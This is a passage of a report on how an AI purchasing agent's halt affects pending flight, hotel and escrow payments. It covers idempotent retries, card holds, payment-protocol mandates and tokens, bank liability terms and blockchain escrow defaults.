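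The tests cover four software tasks with a single decision in each, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen with purchases. But a transcript from the trade-fair task could easily contain separate keys for the flight, the hotel and the escrow deposit, and a cheaper backup model might pick the wrong one. The harness could avoid this by storing each key with its purchase and attaching it without involving the model. It would also have to check that the key had not expired. The benchmark never tests this, because it assumes keys last 24 hours and sends every retry within 30 seconds.

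### What the agent needs to know about the airline

Whether a retry is safe depends mostly on facts about the other company. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the ones that matter. The first is whether the company suppresses repeated requests, and for how long. The second is whether a query shows what happened to a particular request or only the present state, and how out of date the result can be. The others are whether there is a limit on how long an accepted request can take, whether a reply means that the work is finished or only that the request arrived, and whether the company can reverse the action, and at what cost.

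If the furniture maker cancels its agent's login during the halt, the outcome of a pending request depends on when the receiving company checks the sender's authority. An airline that checks only when it accepts a request will still issue the ticket after the login is cancelled, and the furniture maker can't prevent that from its own side.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a planning program could use such facts to guide a model. They ran two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated situations, each with a hidden true state. Each model ran each situation twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommended next step as well, which made 58 pairs of runs. A separate check blocked unsafe actions in both runs. A run counted as a certified completion only if the task was safely finished in every state that fitted the evidence.

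The models reached 30 certified completions with the recommendations and 9 without them. In every pair where the run without recommendations succeeded, the run with them did too. In four pairs that involved an expired key, the models completed all four with recommendations and none without. The safety check rejected 317 proposals from the models that had only the evidence and 123 from those with recommendations.

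The planner may not have been needed. In a separate comparison without language models, Zhu and colleagues found that fixed rules for checking, waiting and retrying completed 28 of 37 situations, as many as the planner, with far less computing time spent choosing actions. They didn't try giving the models advice based on the rules.

The larger limitation is that the planner received a complete list of what each provider might do, including every possible delay and the results of future attempts, and only had to work out which entry was true. No airline publishes such a list. If the list omits what actually happens, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the program can detect this only if a later observation contradicts the list. The test situations also came from the same 19 families of tasks that Zhu and colleagues had used to develop the system. The result supports giving an agent explicit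 recovery advice where the provider's behaviour is well documented, but it is weak evidence about an airline whose website stopped responding.

### The $640 ticket after each halt

However long the halt lasts, the harness should start by treating the request's outcome as unknown. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that does this. When it reopens after a crash, it doesn't resend a request whose outcome is unknown, and it looks for a receipt only if the provider offers a reliable way to get one. Restoring an agent from an old checkpoint can also repeat a purchase, a risk covered in the section on stopping in stages.

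**After ten minutes,** the original request may still be running. If the airline accepts keys and the harness saved the one it used, the agent should retry at once with the same key and the same details. Every retention period in the table is longer than ten minutes, though Nuvei's leaves only a few minutes to spare. If the fare has changed, the agent shouldn't change the amount in the retry, because the details would no longer match the original request. Stripe, for example, rejects retries that don't match.

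Without a key, the agent should search for a booking under the traveller's name. Finding one would confirm that the request went through, but if there is none, the request may still be waiting to be processed. In Limbo's variable-delay test, 38% of late requests took more than 15 minutes. Li chose those delays rather than measuring them at real companies, but an agent that knows nothing about the airline's queues can't assume the airline is faster. A pending card charge would be a reason not to buy again, although it wouldn't prove that the airline had issued a ticket.

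Waiting can cost money if fares are rising. Suppose the fare will go up by $80 before the outcome becomes clear, and let p be the probability that the first request has succeeded or will succeed. Buying again now wastes $640 with probability p, while waiting costs $80 with probability 1 − p. Buying again therefore has the lower expected cost only if p is below 80/720, or about 11%. An agent that has only seen a timeout could rarely justify an estimate that low, so it should normally wait and search again, or ask a person to call the airline. In Limbo, agents that could not check a result asked the simulated human operator in 87% of the relevant cases, and produced fewer duplicates than agents that had a search and trusted it.

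After 15 hours, a search is much more informative because an online ticket request has probably succeeded or failed by then, though it could in theory still be waiting. A person or the agent should look for the booking first and then check the card account. If neither shows anything, a retry with the original key is still safe under Stripe's v1 terms for at most nine more hours, but at Nuvei the key expired long ago.

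If an account suspension like Belo's caused the halt, the key may be locked in the suspended account along with the transcript. The furniture maker then can't use it, even though the receiver still has it. Someone would have to search the company's email for a confirmation and call the airline if there isn't one. Resending the request with a new key wouldn't prevent a duplicate if the first request had gone through.

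**After 18 days,** a person should take over. The request has almost certainly succeeded or failed by then, so the airline's records are the best evidence. The key may have expired, and even if it hasn't, the agent shouldn't retry automatically, because the company may have booked another flight or decided not to go to the fair. If the airline finds a ticket, nobody needs to buy one. If it finds neither a ticket nor a payment and confirms that nothing is pending, the furniture maker can decide whether it still wants to travel and, if so, buy a ticket at the current fare with a new key.

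The call will go faster if the agent left a usable record. Zhu and colleagues recommend handing over the requests already made, the effects known to have occurred, the possibilities still open and the actions still allowed. For the flight, the record should include the traveller's name, route, amount, time of the request and key. It should also state that the agent never learned whether it had bought the ticket.

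## Half-completed purchases and who owes what

The hotel booking's status is clearer than the flight's, because the hotel has accepted the booking. The purchase is still half complete, since the $1,200 is only on hold and nobody has stayed in the room.

What the furniture maker owes after a halt depends on both the contract and the payment, and a change to one doesn't always change the other. A card hold can lapse while the hotel booking stays in force, and cancelling a booking doesn't automatically return money the hotel has already collected.

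### How a card payment moves

A card purchase usually involves two messages, an authorization and a capture. The seller's payment processor first sends the authorization, which requests the card issuer's approval for the amount. If the issuer agrees, it places a hold, and the buyer can't spend that amount on anything else. The seller then sends the capture to claim some or all of the held amount, and the money moves over the next few days. Many online shops authorize the payment when a customer orders and capture it when they ship.

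Before capturing a payment, the seller can void the authorization, which releases the hold. After capture, it has to send a refund instead, which is a separate payment back to the buyer. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask the card issuer to open a dispute, which may recover the money.

| Stage at the halt | Who holds the money | Who can move it next | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order created, not yet paid | The buyer | The buyer, by paying | The seller usually drops the order, unless it agreed to send a bill |
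| Authorization hold | The buyer, but the issuer has reserved it | The seller, by capturing or voiding | The hold lapses, typically after about a week for an online purchase and up to about 30 days for a hotel |
| Capture | The seller's processor, then the seller | The seller, by refunding | The seller keeps the money and delivers |
| Shipment | The seller | The seller, by refunding, or the buyer's bank after a dispute | The goods arrive and the return period runs out |
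| Void | The buyer | The buyer | The reserved amount becomes available again, sometimes after a few days |
| Refund | The seller until it sends the refund, then the banks | The seller, then the banks | A refund already sent will arrive, but one that the seller only promised may not |
| Dispute | Often the buyer, provisionally | The card issuer, after hearing both sides | A side that misses a deadline usually loses |

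The seller can finish most purchases without the agent once the issuer has authorized the payment. The agent's absence matters when the buyer wants something other than the default, such as a cancellation or a return, or when somebody has to answer a question before a deadline.

The hold periods in the table are typical, but actual periods depend on the card network, the kind of seller and the issuer, which may release a hold early. Hotels and car-hire firms get longer holds because they often don't know the final bill when the customer books. If a hold lapses before the seller has captured the money, the seller can usually ask for a new authorization, so a lapsed hold doesn't reliably mean the order has been cancelled.

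### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Card systems assume that a person chooses to pay. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which gives sellers and banks a way to check that an agent has permission. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, is taking over the protocol's development.

In AP2, an agent's permission is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. Both come in an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase. Some of AP2's technical pages use the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

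If the hotel accepted AP2, the booking would go roughly as follows, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

1. An employee of the furniture maker approves open mandates for a room costing up to $1,300, on a screen that the AI model doesn't control. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so only software holding the matching private key can use them.
2. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel sends back a signed description of the booking and its price.
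3. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that booking and presents them together with the open ones.
4. The hotel, its payment processor and the company that supplies the payment credential check the signatures and the limits.
5. The hotel returns a signed checkout receipt and the processor a payment receipt, each of which records success or an error.

If the agent halts before step 3, it has bought nothing, and any open mandates with an expiry time will lapse on their own. AP2 makes the expiry time optional but recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. The sample mandates in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour. With a one-hour mandate, an agent could probably carry on after ten minutes but would need fresh approval after 15 hours. Without an expiry time, an agent that restarted on day 18 could still book a room that the company no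 longer wanted.

If the agent is halted between steps 3 and 5, the outcome of the charge is unknown, as it was for the flight. Under AP2, the agent must not present another mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. This keeps it from booking a second room, but it also leaves the agent stuck if the receipt goes missing. Somebody would then have to ask the hotel, or the company that supplied the payment credential, which should have its own copy of the payment receipt. AP2 doesn't yet include an automatic way to fetch missing records.

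The rule also depends heavily on the agent's own software. Banks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. An agent that had lost its transcript would have no record that it was waiting for a receipt, and might sign a second set of mandates.

A halt after step 5 leaves a finished authorization and an accepted booking. The expiry time has no further effect, because it limits when the agent can use the mandate, not how long the hotel must keep the room. Whatever shopping protocol the hotel uses alongside AP2 governs cancellations and refunds.

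AP2's documentation gives no procedure for a user to revoke a mandate after signing it. It recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but this may not help if the shopping agent has halted. If only the model is unavailable, the harness might still be able to display and delete the mandates. If the provider has suspended the whole account, as in Belo's case, the furniture maker may have no list of what it has signed. The private key could be locked in the account too, in which case nobody could use the open mandates and a replacement agent would need new ones.

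### Checkout sessions and limited payment tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol covers more of the shopping process. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created it, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. An agent opens a checkout session with a seller, fills the basket, chooses delivery and completes the session by handing over a payment token.

In Adyen's version, the agent can also cancel an active session, which releases any stock the seller has set aside. This step is optional, and a halted agent can't take it, so the stock stays reserved until the seller's time limit expires, if there is one. During a trade fair, a hotel could turn away a guest because an abandoned checkout is holding a room. Once the agent has completed a session, the order is placed, and a buyer who doesn't want it has to cancel under the seller's terms.

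The payment token limits what the seller can charge. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token for a single seller, with a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The seller never sees the full card number. Worldpay's equivalent is also tied to the checkout session and can be used only once. Visa and Mastercard supply their own tokens for agents. According to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe obtains one of these that fits what the customer has authorized and passes it to the agent.

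The hotel can charge a Stripe token while the agent is off because it already has the token. It can't use an AP2 open mandate until the agent signs a closed one. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* is valid for 24 hours, so a hotel that received one like it just before the halt could still charge it 15 hours later, but not after 18 days.

Stripe lets the agent revoke a token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it. In this system the agent is the business that runs the shopping software and stores the card in its Stripe account. The furniture maker would have to ask that business to revoke the token, or ask its card issuer to block the charge. Stripe also notifies the agent when a seller uses a token, so the agent can tell the buyer. If the agent's server is off, the notification may not get through.

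Revoking a token before the hotel uses it blocks the payment. Stripe describes no effect on existing payments, and it handles later events such as refunds as though the seller had received the payment details directly. A hold the hotel has already placed would therefore most likely remain, and the hotel could probably still capture it.

In both cases the booking still stands. If a hotel accepts a booking and then finds that the payment token doesn't work, the customer hasn't paid. The hotel may ask for another card or, if its terms allow, cancel the room and charge a fee. A furniture maker that wants to cancel the booking has to tell the hotel.

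### When an agent's purchase binds its owner

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The statute defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, which covers a purchasing agent built on an AI model. Ordinary contract law still determines whether a particular exchange formed a contract and on what terms.

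The parties to the contract are the furniture maker and the hotel, not the agent, and both still exist after the halt. If an employee had booked the room and fallen ill the next morning, the company would still have the room. The same reasoning applies when a machine crashes or Anthropic suspends a model.

The furniture maker can usually withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted yet, but it has to tell the other party, and halting the agent doesn't do that. Suppose the agent has offered $1,200 for the room and the hotel hasn't answered. If the hotel accepts before the offer is withdrawn or lapses, the two companies have a contract, even though the agent was off at the time.

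UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Like section 14, it prevents a party from escaping a contract merely because software made it without human involvement. It also lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed on one, responsibility falls on the person who uses the system for that purpose, here the furniture maker.

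The model law makes an exception for surprising behaviour. The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If a restarted agent booked the same room for the same traveller 11 times, the hotel should notice. A single duplicate is a more likely mistake, but the exception would help less with it because the hotel might think the second booking was for a colleague. The exception wouldn't help at all with the original booking, which the furniture maker wanted when the agent made it.

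The hotel is in the euro area, and under its booking terms, local law may apply instead of an American state's. This would rarely change the basic result, since legal systems generally don't treat a buyer's computer failure as a cancellation.

### What cancellation rights and disputes can repair

The hotel's own cancellation terms are likely to be the furniture maker's best remedy, because the law offers a business buyer less. In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but a furniture maker is not a consumer. Even for consumers, the right doesn't cover hotel rooms for particular dates or goods made to the customer's specification.

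The flight may be a little easier to cancel. The US Department of Transportation has long required airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, provided the customer books directly and at least a week before departure. If the rule covers this flight and the airline has chosen to offer cancellation, a company that finds two tickets after 15 hours has up to nine hours to return one before the non-refundable terms apply in full.

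Card disputes cover a fairly narrow set of problems. A buyer can generally dispute a charge it didn't authorize, a purchase that never arrived, or an order it cancelled correctly. Halting the agent doesn't give the buyer any of these grounds against the hotel. If the room is ready and nobody turns up, the hotel has done what it promised. A dispute would help if the furniture maker cancelled in time and the hotel still collected the $1,200.

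Card networks commonly allow around 120 days to open a dispute, so an 18-day halt seldom uses up all of that time. A halt is more dangerous when a dispute is already open, because the issuer may set a much shorter deadline for documents and send the request to an address that only the agent checks.

AP2's mandates and receipts could serve as evidence in such a case. They would help the buyer if the agent had exceeded the signed limits and the seller had accepted the order anyway. They would help the seller if the purchase was within the limits, since the buyer could hardly claim it never gave permission. AP2 does not specify how banks and card networks should use this evidence.

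Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said it was unclear who had to fix a purchase an agent made by mistake, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*. Banks have since begun to resolve this in their own favour.

### Banks' terms for agents' errors

Like Chase and Charles Schwab, Citigroup said in October 2026 that it would block third-party agents that log in with a customer's password. Wells Fargo chose to allow them at the customer's risk. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) summarises the terms.

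Wells Fargo's new section on AI agents, effective 24 November, treats every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer. The bank accepts no duty to monitor agents and can end their access at any time. Chase's updated agreement treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. National Law Review gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, but More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that it has been in force since 27 October. Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the result "a liability transfer".

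Citi holds customers responsible for what a third-party agent does in their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citizens and PNC have made similar changes. Customers take on no such extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. Shops are moving in the same direction, and Target now classes purchases by agents as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

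The principle that customers are responsible for what their delegates do predates AI agents. Before its section on AI, the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* makes a customer responsible for everything a human delegate does in the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". This responsibility lasts until the customer has told the bank that the delegate's authority is over and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act. The agreement also governs the bank's online service for businesses, so a furniture maker would be subject to it.

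Wells Fargo has added a proof requirement for customers who use AI agents, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report that draws on Wired and American Banker. Customers must withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until the bank has been told.

This matters because a halted agent keeps its authority. If it had scheduled Monday payments to the stand builder from the company's bank account, each one made during the halt would count as the customer's own. The furniture maker should therefore notify the bank on the day of the halt, even though the agent appears to be doing nothing, and keep a copy of the notice. Realtid also reports a harder question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, who asked what happens if the customer can prove that it ordered the agent to stop but the agent carried on.

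The terms don't override the law. As Black Enterprise notes, federal consumer protection may still cover some unauthorized electronic transactions. But under the federal rules on electronic transfers, a payment normally isn't unauthorized if the customer gave access to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop. The rules were written with people in mind, and it isn't settled how they apply to software. They also protect only personal or household accounts, so the furniture maker would have to rely on its contract with the bank and on commercial law.

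David Sacks, a technology investor, has argued for letting customers use agents in their accounts (The Blaze, 2026). Responding to reports suggesting that agents were logging in to bank accounts, he wrote that most were acting for customers who had shared their passwords, which might break a bank's rules but wasn't a cyberattack. He wanted banks to build connections through which users can "grant, limit, and revoke access", and gave American Express's link with Meta's assistant Muse as an example. He accepted read-only access as a sensible interim step and agreed that full access with a customer's password carried a different kind of risk.

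The banks' security argument is reasonable, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer, has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record. But the banks also have money at stake. National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, that agents could move household savings out of accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

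Sacks has the better case on revocation. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained the demand for proof by saying that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. An official connection would largely solve that problem because the bank would have its own record of when the customer withdrew access. It would also let the furniture maker shut out a halted agent without help from the agent's provider.

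Such a connection wouldn't determine who pays for mistakes made before the customer withdraws access. According to a second-hand account in Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered with it. The account doesn't establish whether the promise would cover a purchase that was correct when the agent made it but became useless during a halt.

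The banks' terms on account access matter less for the hotel booking than they might seem to, because the agent used a card and the furniture maker authorized the booking.

### The $1,200 hold after each halt

The cost of the halt depends on dates that the hotel and the card issuer set. Suppose the agent booked the room just before it halted and the stay begins 25 days later. The furniture maker can cancel for free until 14 days before arrival, which is day 11. After that, cancelling or not showing up costs $200.

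A ten-minute halt doesn't affect the hotel booking, but an agent that restarts with an incomplete transcript might book again. A second hold would bring the reserved total to $2,400 and might use up the card's limit, causing the flight payment to fail. The agent should check for an existing booking before making a new one.

After 15 hours the hold is still in place and cancellation is still free. The card account should show a pending $1,200 next to the hotel's name, so the company can find the booking even if it has lost the transcript. An employee should call the hotel, confirm the dates and note day 11.

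After 18 days the free cancellation period is over, and whether the hold remains depends on its length. A seven-day hold would have lapsed on day 7, so the $1,200 is available again and the card account may show no sign of the booking. An employee who checks only the account could easily conclude that the purchase failed and book a second hotel. A 30-day hold would last until day 30 unless the hotel captured or released it first. While it lasts, the booking is easier to find, but the company can't use that $1,200 of its credit limit.

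If the furniture maker still wants to attend the fair, it has a room and owes the hotel $1,200, as planned. If it has given up on the fair, it should cancel and pay the $200. With a 30-day hold, the hotel could capture $200 and release the other $1,000. If the hold had lapsed, the hotel would have to charge a card it had kept on file or send a bill.

Closing the card wouldn't remove the debt, and a company that does want the room could lose it if the hotel can't collect payment. A reminder for day 10 in an employee's calendar, set when the agent made the booking, would have saved the $200.

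## Money in escrow when the buyer's agent is gone

The $2,000 for the stand design has already left the furniture maker's account, unlike the $1,200 on hold for the hotel. Suppose the money is in a smart contract, a program that holds the stablecoins and pays them out under fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so it keeps running after the agent is halted. What happens to the deposit after a halt depends on who else can move it and where it goes if nobody decides.

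### States and defaults

An escrow for a piece of work has five main states. The judge in the table is whoever decides whether the work is good enough, and may be the buyer, an outsider or another program.

| State | What it means | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | The money is in escrow and the designer is working | The designer, by delivering, or the judge, by rejecting |
| Delivered | The designer has submitted the design | The judge, by accepting or rejecting |
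| Accepted | The designer has the money | Nobody |
| Rejected | The buyer has the money back | Nobody |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a decision | Nobody, once the money has gone where the default rule sends it |

After the deadline, a funded or delivered escrow can expire. A refund default then returns the money to the buyer, even if the designer finished on time and the buyer's agent was off. A release default pays the designer, even if nobody has looked at the design. A sensible release default applies only after delivery, since otherwise a designer could be paid for doing nothing. Some freelance marketplaces pay automatically if the client doesn't respond within a set period after delivery.

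Suppose a share q of delivered designs are good enough. If the agent stays silent, a refund default sends $2,000 to the wrong party with probability q, and a release default does so with probability 1 − q. At q = 90%, the refund default is wrong nine times as often. But q also depends on which default applies. Designers have less reason to do good work if they know nobody will check it, and buyers have a reason to stay silent if silence gets them a refund.

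A smart contract can't start itself, so somebody has to send it a transaction after the deadline to trigger the default outcome. Escrow designs differ on who may do this.

### The job escrow in ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for a standard job escrow on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. It also uses the name Agentic Commerce Protocol, but it is separate from the checkout protocol of the same name from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta.

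The client creates a job with an expiry time, names a provider and an evaluator, and pays the agreed budget into the contract. From then until the job expires, only the evaluator can reject it. Once the provider has submitted the work, only the evaluator can accept it. If the job expires without a decision, the contract can return the full budget to the client, even if the provider has submitted the work.

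Crapis and colleagues argue that the provider is protected because the client can't take the money back alone once the work is submitted. But the draft weakens that protection by letting the client be its own evaluator. A client in that role could take the design, say nothing and collect a refund at expiry. A halted agent would do the same by accident, and the designer couldn't tell whether the silence was deliberate.

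One participant in the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, asked why the client can't release the money itself, which would be quicker when there is no dispute. Release by the client would also help if an outside evaluator had halted while the client was still working.

The draft recommends that anyone be able to trigger the refund after expiry, but a contract may restrict this to the client. The draft also doesn't require contracts to block acceptance after expiry, so the evaluator can still pay the provider until someone triggers the refund. The designer has no reason to trigger it, strangers have little reason to, and a halted agent is unable to. The $2,000 could therefore still be in the contract on day 18, when a restarted agent could approve the design. The designer can't rely on this, because under the recommended rule anyone could trigger the refund first.

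### Payments that are final at once

x402 is a protocol for paying for something on the web in the same exchange that requests it. The agent asks for a resource, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the signature attached. The seller then has the payment submitted to the blockchain and sends the resource.

Coinbase says payments under x402's two basic schemes are irreversible, so a refund is a new transfer that the seller has to choose to send. When the agent halts, either it hasn't signed a payment, or the seller has the money or can still collect it. If the agent stops after signing but before the reply arrives, the buyer has paid for something nobody receives. Each signed payment works only once, much like a request with an idempotency key, but a restarted agent that signs a new one will pay again.

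This is tolerable for a five-cent price lookup. But if the agent had paid the designer this way, the $2,000 would have been gone before the work began, and the furniture maker would have no deposit to reclaim if the design never came. The x402 documentation now also lists auth-capture, a scheme that holds the money in escrow for purchases that may need a refund.

### Authorize and capture on a blockchain

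Auth-capture uses the escrow in the Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify launched in 2025. The protocol copies the authorization, capture, void and refund of a card payment, except that authorizing moves the buyer's money into escrow instead of reserving it. An operator, either a company or a smart contract, submits these transactions for both sides and can also authorize and capture in one step. According to Shopify, the operator can't change the recipient, the maximum amount or the deadlines, because the buyer has signed them.

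The sixth operation, reclaim, lets the buyer take the money back without the operator's help if the authorization expires before the operator has captured or voided the payment. A card hold lapses on its own, but a reclaim requires the buyer to act, so the money can stay in escrow for as long as the buyer's agent is off.

The contract can't detect whether the seller has delivered anything. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose rules for connecting the contract to the seller's own booking or order system. They work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in their reference version, and they have not yet measured a working system.

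1. **Quote.** The agent asks for a price. The seller's system sets aside the room, stock or appointment for a limited time, and the agent receives a signed offer with the price and every deadline.
2. **Timed hold.** The agent signs the payment, and the operator moves the money into escrow.
3. **Fulfilment.** The operator's software tells the seller's system to commit, for example by issuing a ticket, and signs a receipt for the result.
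4. **Capture.** The operator submits proof of the receipt, and the contract pays the seller minus a fee.
5. **Void or reclaim.** If the seller can't deliver, the operator voids the payment. If the operator does nothing before the escrow expires, anyone can trigger the buyer's refund.
6. **Refund.** If the buyer cancels after capture, the seller's system works out the refund under its own terms and the operator sends that amount.

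For a ticket or a hotel room, the seller and the operator can finish the purchase without the agent once the money is in escrow.

The seller's reservation and the escrow run on separate clocks, and nothing can make them expire at the same instant. Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore add an earlier deadline for committing. If *t*ₑ is when the seller's reservation lapses, *t*ₕ when the escrow expires and *t*ᵢ the last moment for committing, the rule is

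*t*ᵢ + *M* < *t*ₕ ≤ *t*ₑ − *δ*.

Here *δ* allows for differences between the clocks, and *M* is the time it takes to send the capture and have the blockchain record it permanently. The reference version sets *δ* at 30 seconds and keeps *M* under five minutes. If a hotel reserves a room until noon, the escrow must expire by 11:59:30. Allowing a full five minutes for *M*, the hotel must commit before 11:54:30. The capture should then go through before the buyer can take the money back.

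The hotel's payment depends on the operator, where a short halt can be expensive even though the same halt in the buyer's agent would be harmless. If the hotel confirms the room at 11:54 and the operator then goes down for ten minutes, the capture arrives too late and fails. The buyer can reclaim the money, leaving the hotel with a confirmed guest and no payment. Under the proposal, the operator must then pay the hotel from its own funds, so the hotel's remaining risk is that the operator can't afford to.

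The proposal also varies who confirms delivery. For shipped orders and travel, the operator's signed receipt is enough to confirm it. The seller is paid immediately, and the buyer has a short period, such as 24 hours, to challenge the payment. For custom orders, the seller's statement is enough, and the buyer has around 72 hours to object. In both cases, the money goes to the seller by default unless the buyer objects in time. If the buyer's agent were halted for 15 hours at the start of a 24-hour period, nine hours would remain to object, but an 18-day halt would outlast either period.

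Freelance work is handled differently because its quality is a matter of opinion. The operator can capture the payment only after the buyer acknowledges the work or an arbiter rules on it. A halted agent can't acknowledge anything, and the escrow still expires at a set time. If no arbiter rules before then, anyone can send the $2,000 back to the furniture maker, so here too the default is a refund rather than payment to the stand designer.

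### Hash time-locked contracts

An escrow contract can hold money on only one blockchain. If the designer accepts payment only on another, the agent might first swap its stablecoins with a trader. Neither side would want to send before the other, but a hash time-locked contract lets them trade without a middleman.

A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a secret but practically impossible to reverse. The contract pays the recipient if they supply the secret behind a given hash before a deadline. Otherwise, the sender can take the money back after the deadline.

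1. The trader invents a secret and locks $2,000 for the agent on blockchain A, with a deadline at hour 48.
2. The agent locks $2,000 for the trader on blockchain B under the same fingerprint, with a deadline at hour 24.
3. The trader collects the money on B by supplying the secret, which makes the secret public.
4. The agent copies the secret and collects the money on A.

If both deadlines were at hour 24, the trader could collect at the last second and leave the agent no time to do the same. The trader could then take back its own deposit and end up with all $4,000. So A's deadline must be later than B's by at least the time the agent needs to notice the secret and get its own transaction recorded.

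Here the agent has at least 24 hours. If it halts just as the trader collects, it can still claim its money after a ten-minute halt, and after a 15-hour halt it has at least nine hours left. After an 18-day halt, both deadlines have passed, and the trader has probably collected on B and taken back its deposit on A. In that case the furniture maker has lost $2,000, although both contracts worked as written. If the trader never revealed the secret, each side can recover its own deposit, and the halt has only caused a delay.

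The trader is at risk too. If it reveals the secret but the blockchain doesn't record its claim before hour 24, the agent can both collect on A and take back its own deposit on B.

A small program on another machine could watch for the secret and make the claim if the agent is off. Some contracts accept a claim from anyone as long as the money goes to the named recipient, in which case the program doesn't need the agent's key. Coinbase mentions these contracts only as a possible addition to x402. They wouldn't replace the design escrow, because knowing a secret doesn't show whether a stand design is good.

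### Lost keys, absent judges and frozen addresses

Money on a blockchain is held at an address, and moving it takes a signature made with that address's private key. If the halted agent held the only copy of the key, the furniture maker can't use the reclaim operation that Shopify describes. ERC-8183 and the Agentic Settlement Protocol can let a stranger trigger the refund, but the money goes back to the address that paid, so the $2,000 would move from escrow into a wallet that nobody at the company can open.

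If the key is in a suspended account like Belo's, the company may get it back with the account. If the key was on a machine that failed without a backup, the company can't recover the money. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, the agent pays from a smart account, a wallet that is itself a smart contract, using a key with a spending limit. If the company keeps a separate owner's key to that wallet, it can recover the refund without the agent.

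The company may also need the details of the payment. In *Add authCapture scheme specification*, the developer A1igator (2026) wrote that either the operator or the parties have to keep track of them after the first exchange. A reviewer objected that a buyer given only an operator's address wouldn't know how to claim a refund. An employee who finds the key but not the transcript would have the same problem.

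The buyer's agent may also have been the evaluator, which decides whether to accept the work. ERC-8183 fixes one evaluator when the client creates the job, so if that is the agent's address, no employee can accept the design without the agent's key. The designer can't appeal within the contract and can only wait for the job to expire. A careful designer would check the evaluator before starting and ask for one that doesn't depend on the buyer's agent.

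The evaluator can be a smart contract, which could accept a decision from either the agent or a named employee. It could also approve the work if neither had objected within three days of delivery, which would change ERC-8183's default from refunding the buyer to releasing the payment. Somebody would still have to send the transaction, but the designer would have a strong incentive to do so.

The third failure comes from the stablecoin. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving it. If Circle blocked the designer's address, the contract couldn't pay the designer, but it could still refund the furniture maker. If Circle blocked the furniture maker's address, the refund would fail and the money would stay in the contract unless the judge accepted the design. If the judge had been halted too, the money would be stuck there.

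*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system in which agents take on paid jobs and the money for every job passes through one shared escrow contract. Blocking that contract's address would stop everyone who uses it. The Commerce Payments Protocol separates the money of different operators, which could limit the damage if each operator's money has its own address.

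Mohammadkhani and colleagues argue that no deposit can be stranded in their system because nobody can pause the buyer's right to reclaim it. A stablecoin issuer could still strand one by blocking an address, since the block acts on the token and not on the escrow. Their list of threats includes a stablecoin losing its dollar value but not a blocked address. Issuers mostly block addresses over sanctions, thefts or court orders, so a block is unlikely to affect a furniture maker. It is more likely if the agent has paid through a shared contract that criminals also use.

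### The Synapse bankruptcy

The 2024 collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies is a well-documented case of customers' money being stuck because an intermediary stopped operating, though it involved neither AI agents nor blockchain escrow. Synapse's software connected financial apps to the banks that held their customers' money. In its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said Synapse was responsible for tracking how much each customer had at each bank and accused it of keeping inadequate records.

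Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. On 11 May, Evolve Bank & Trust lost access to the Synapse dashboard that showed customers' balances. Synapse also stopped sending Evolve its daily ledger reports. Evolve froze its customers' accounts that day. A second bank, Lineage, also froze accounts. Customers couldn't use their debit cards, pay bills or receive their wages.

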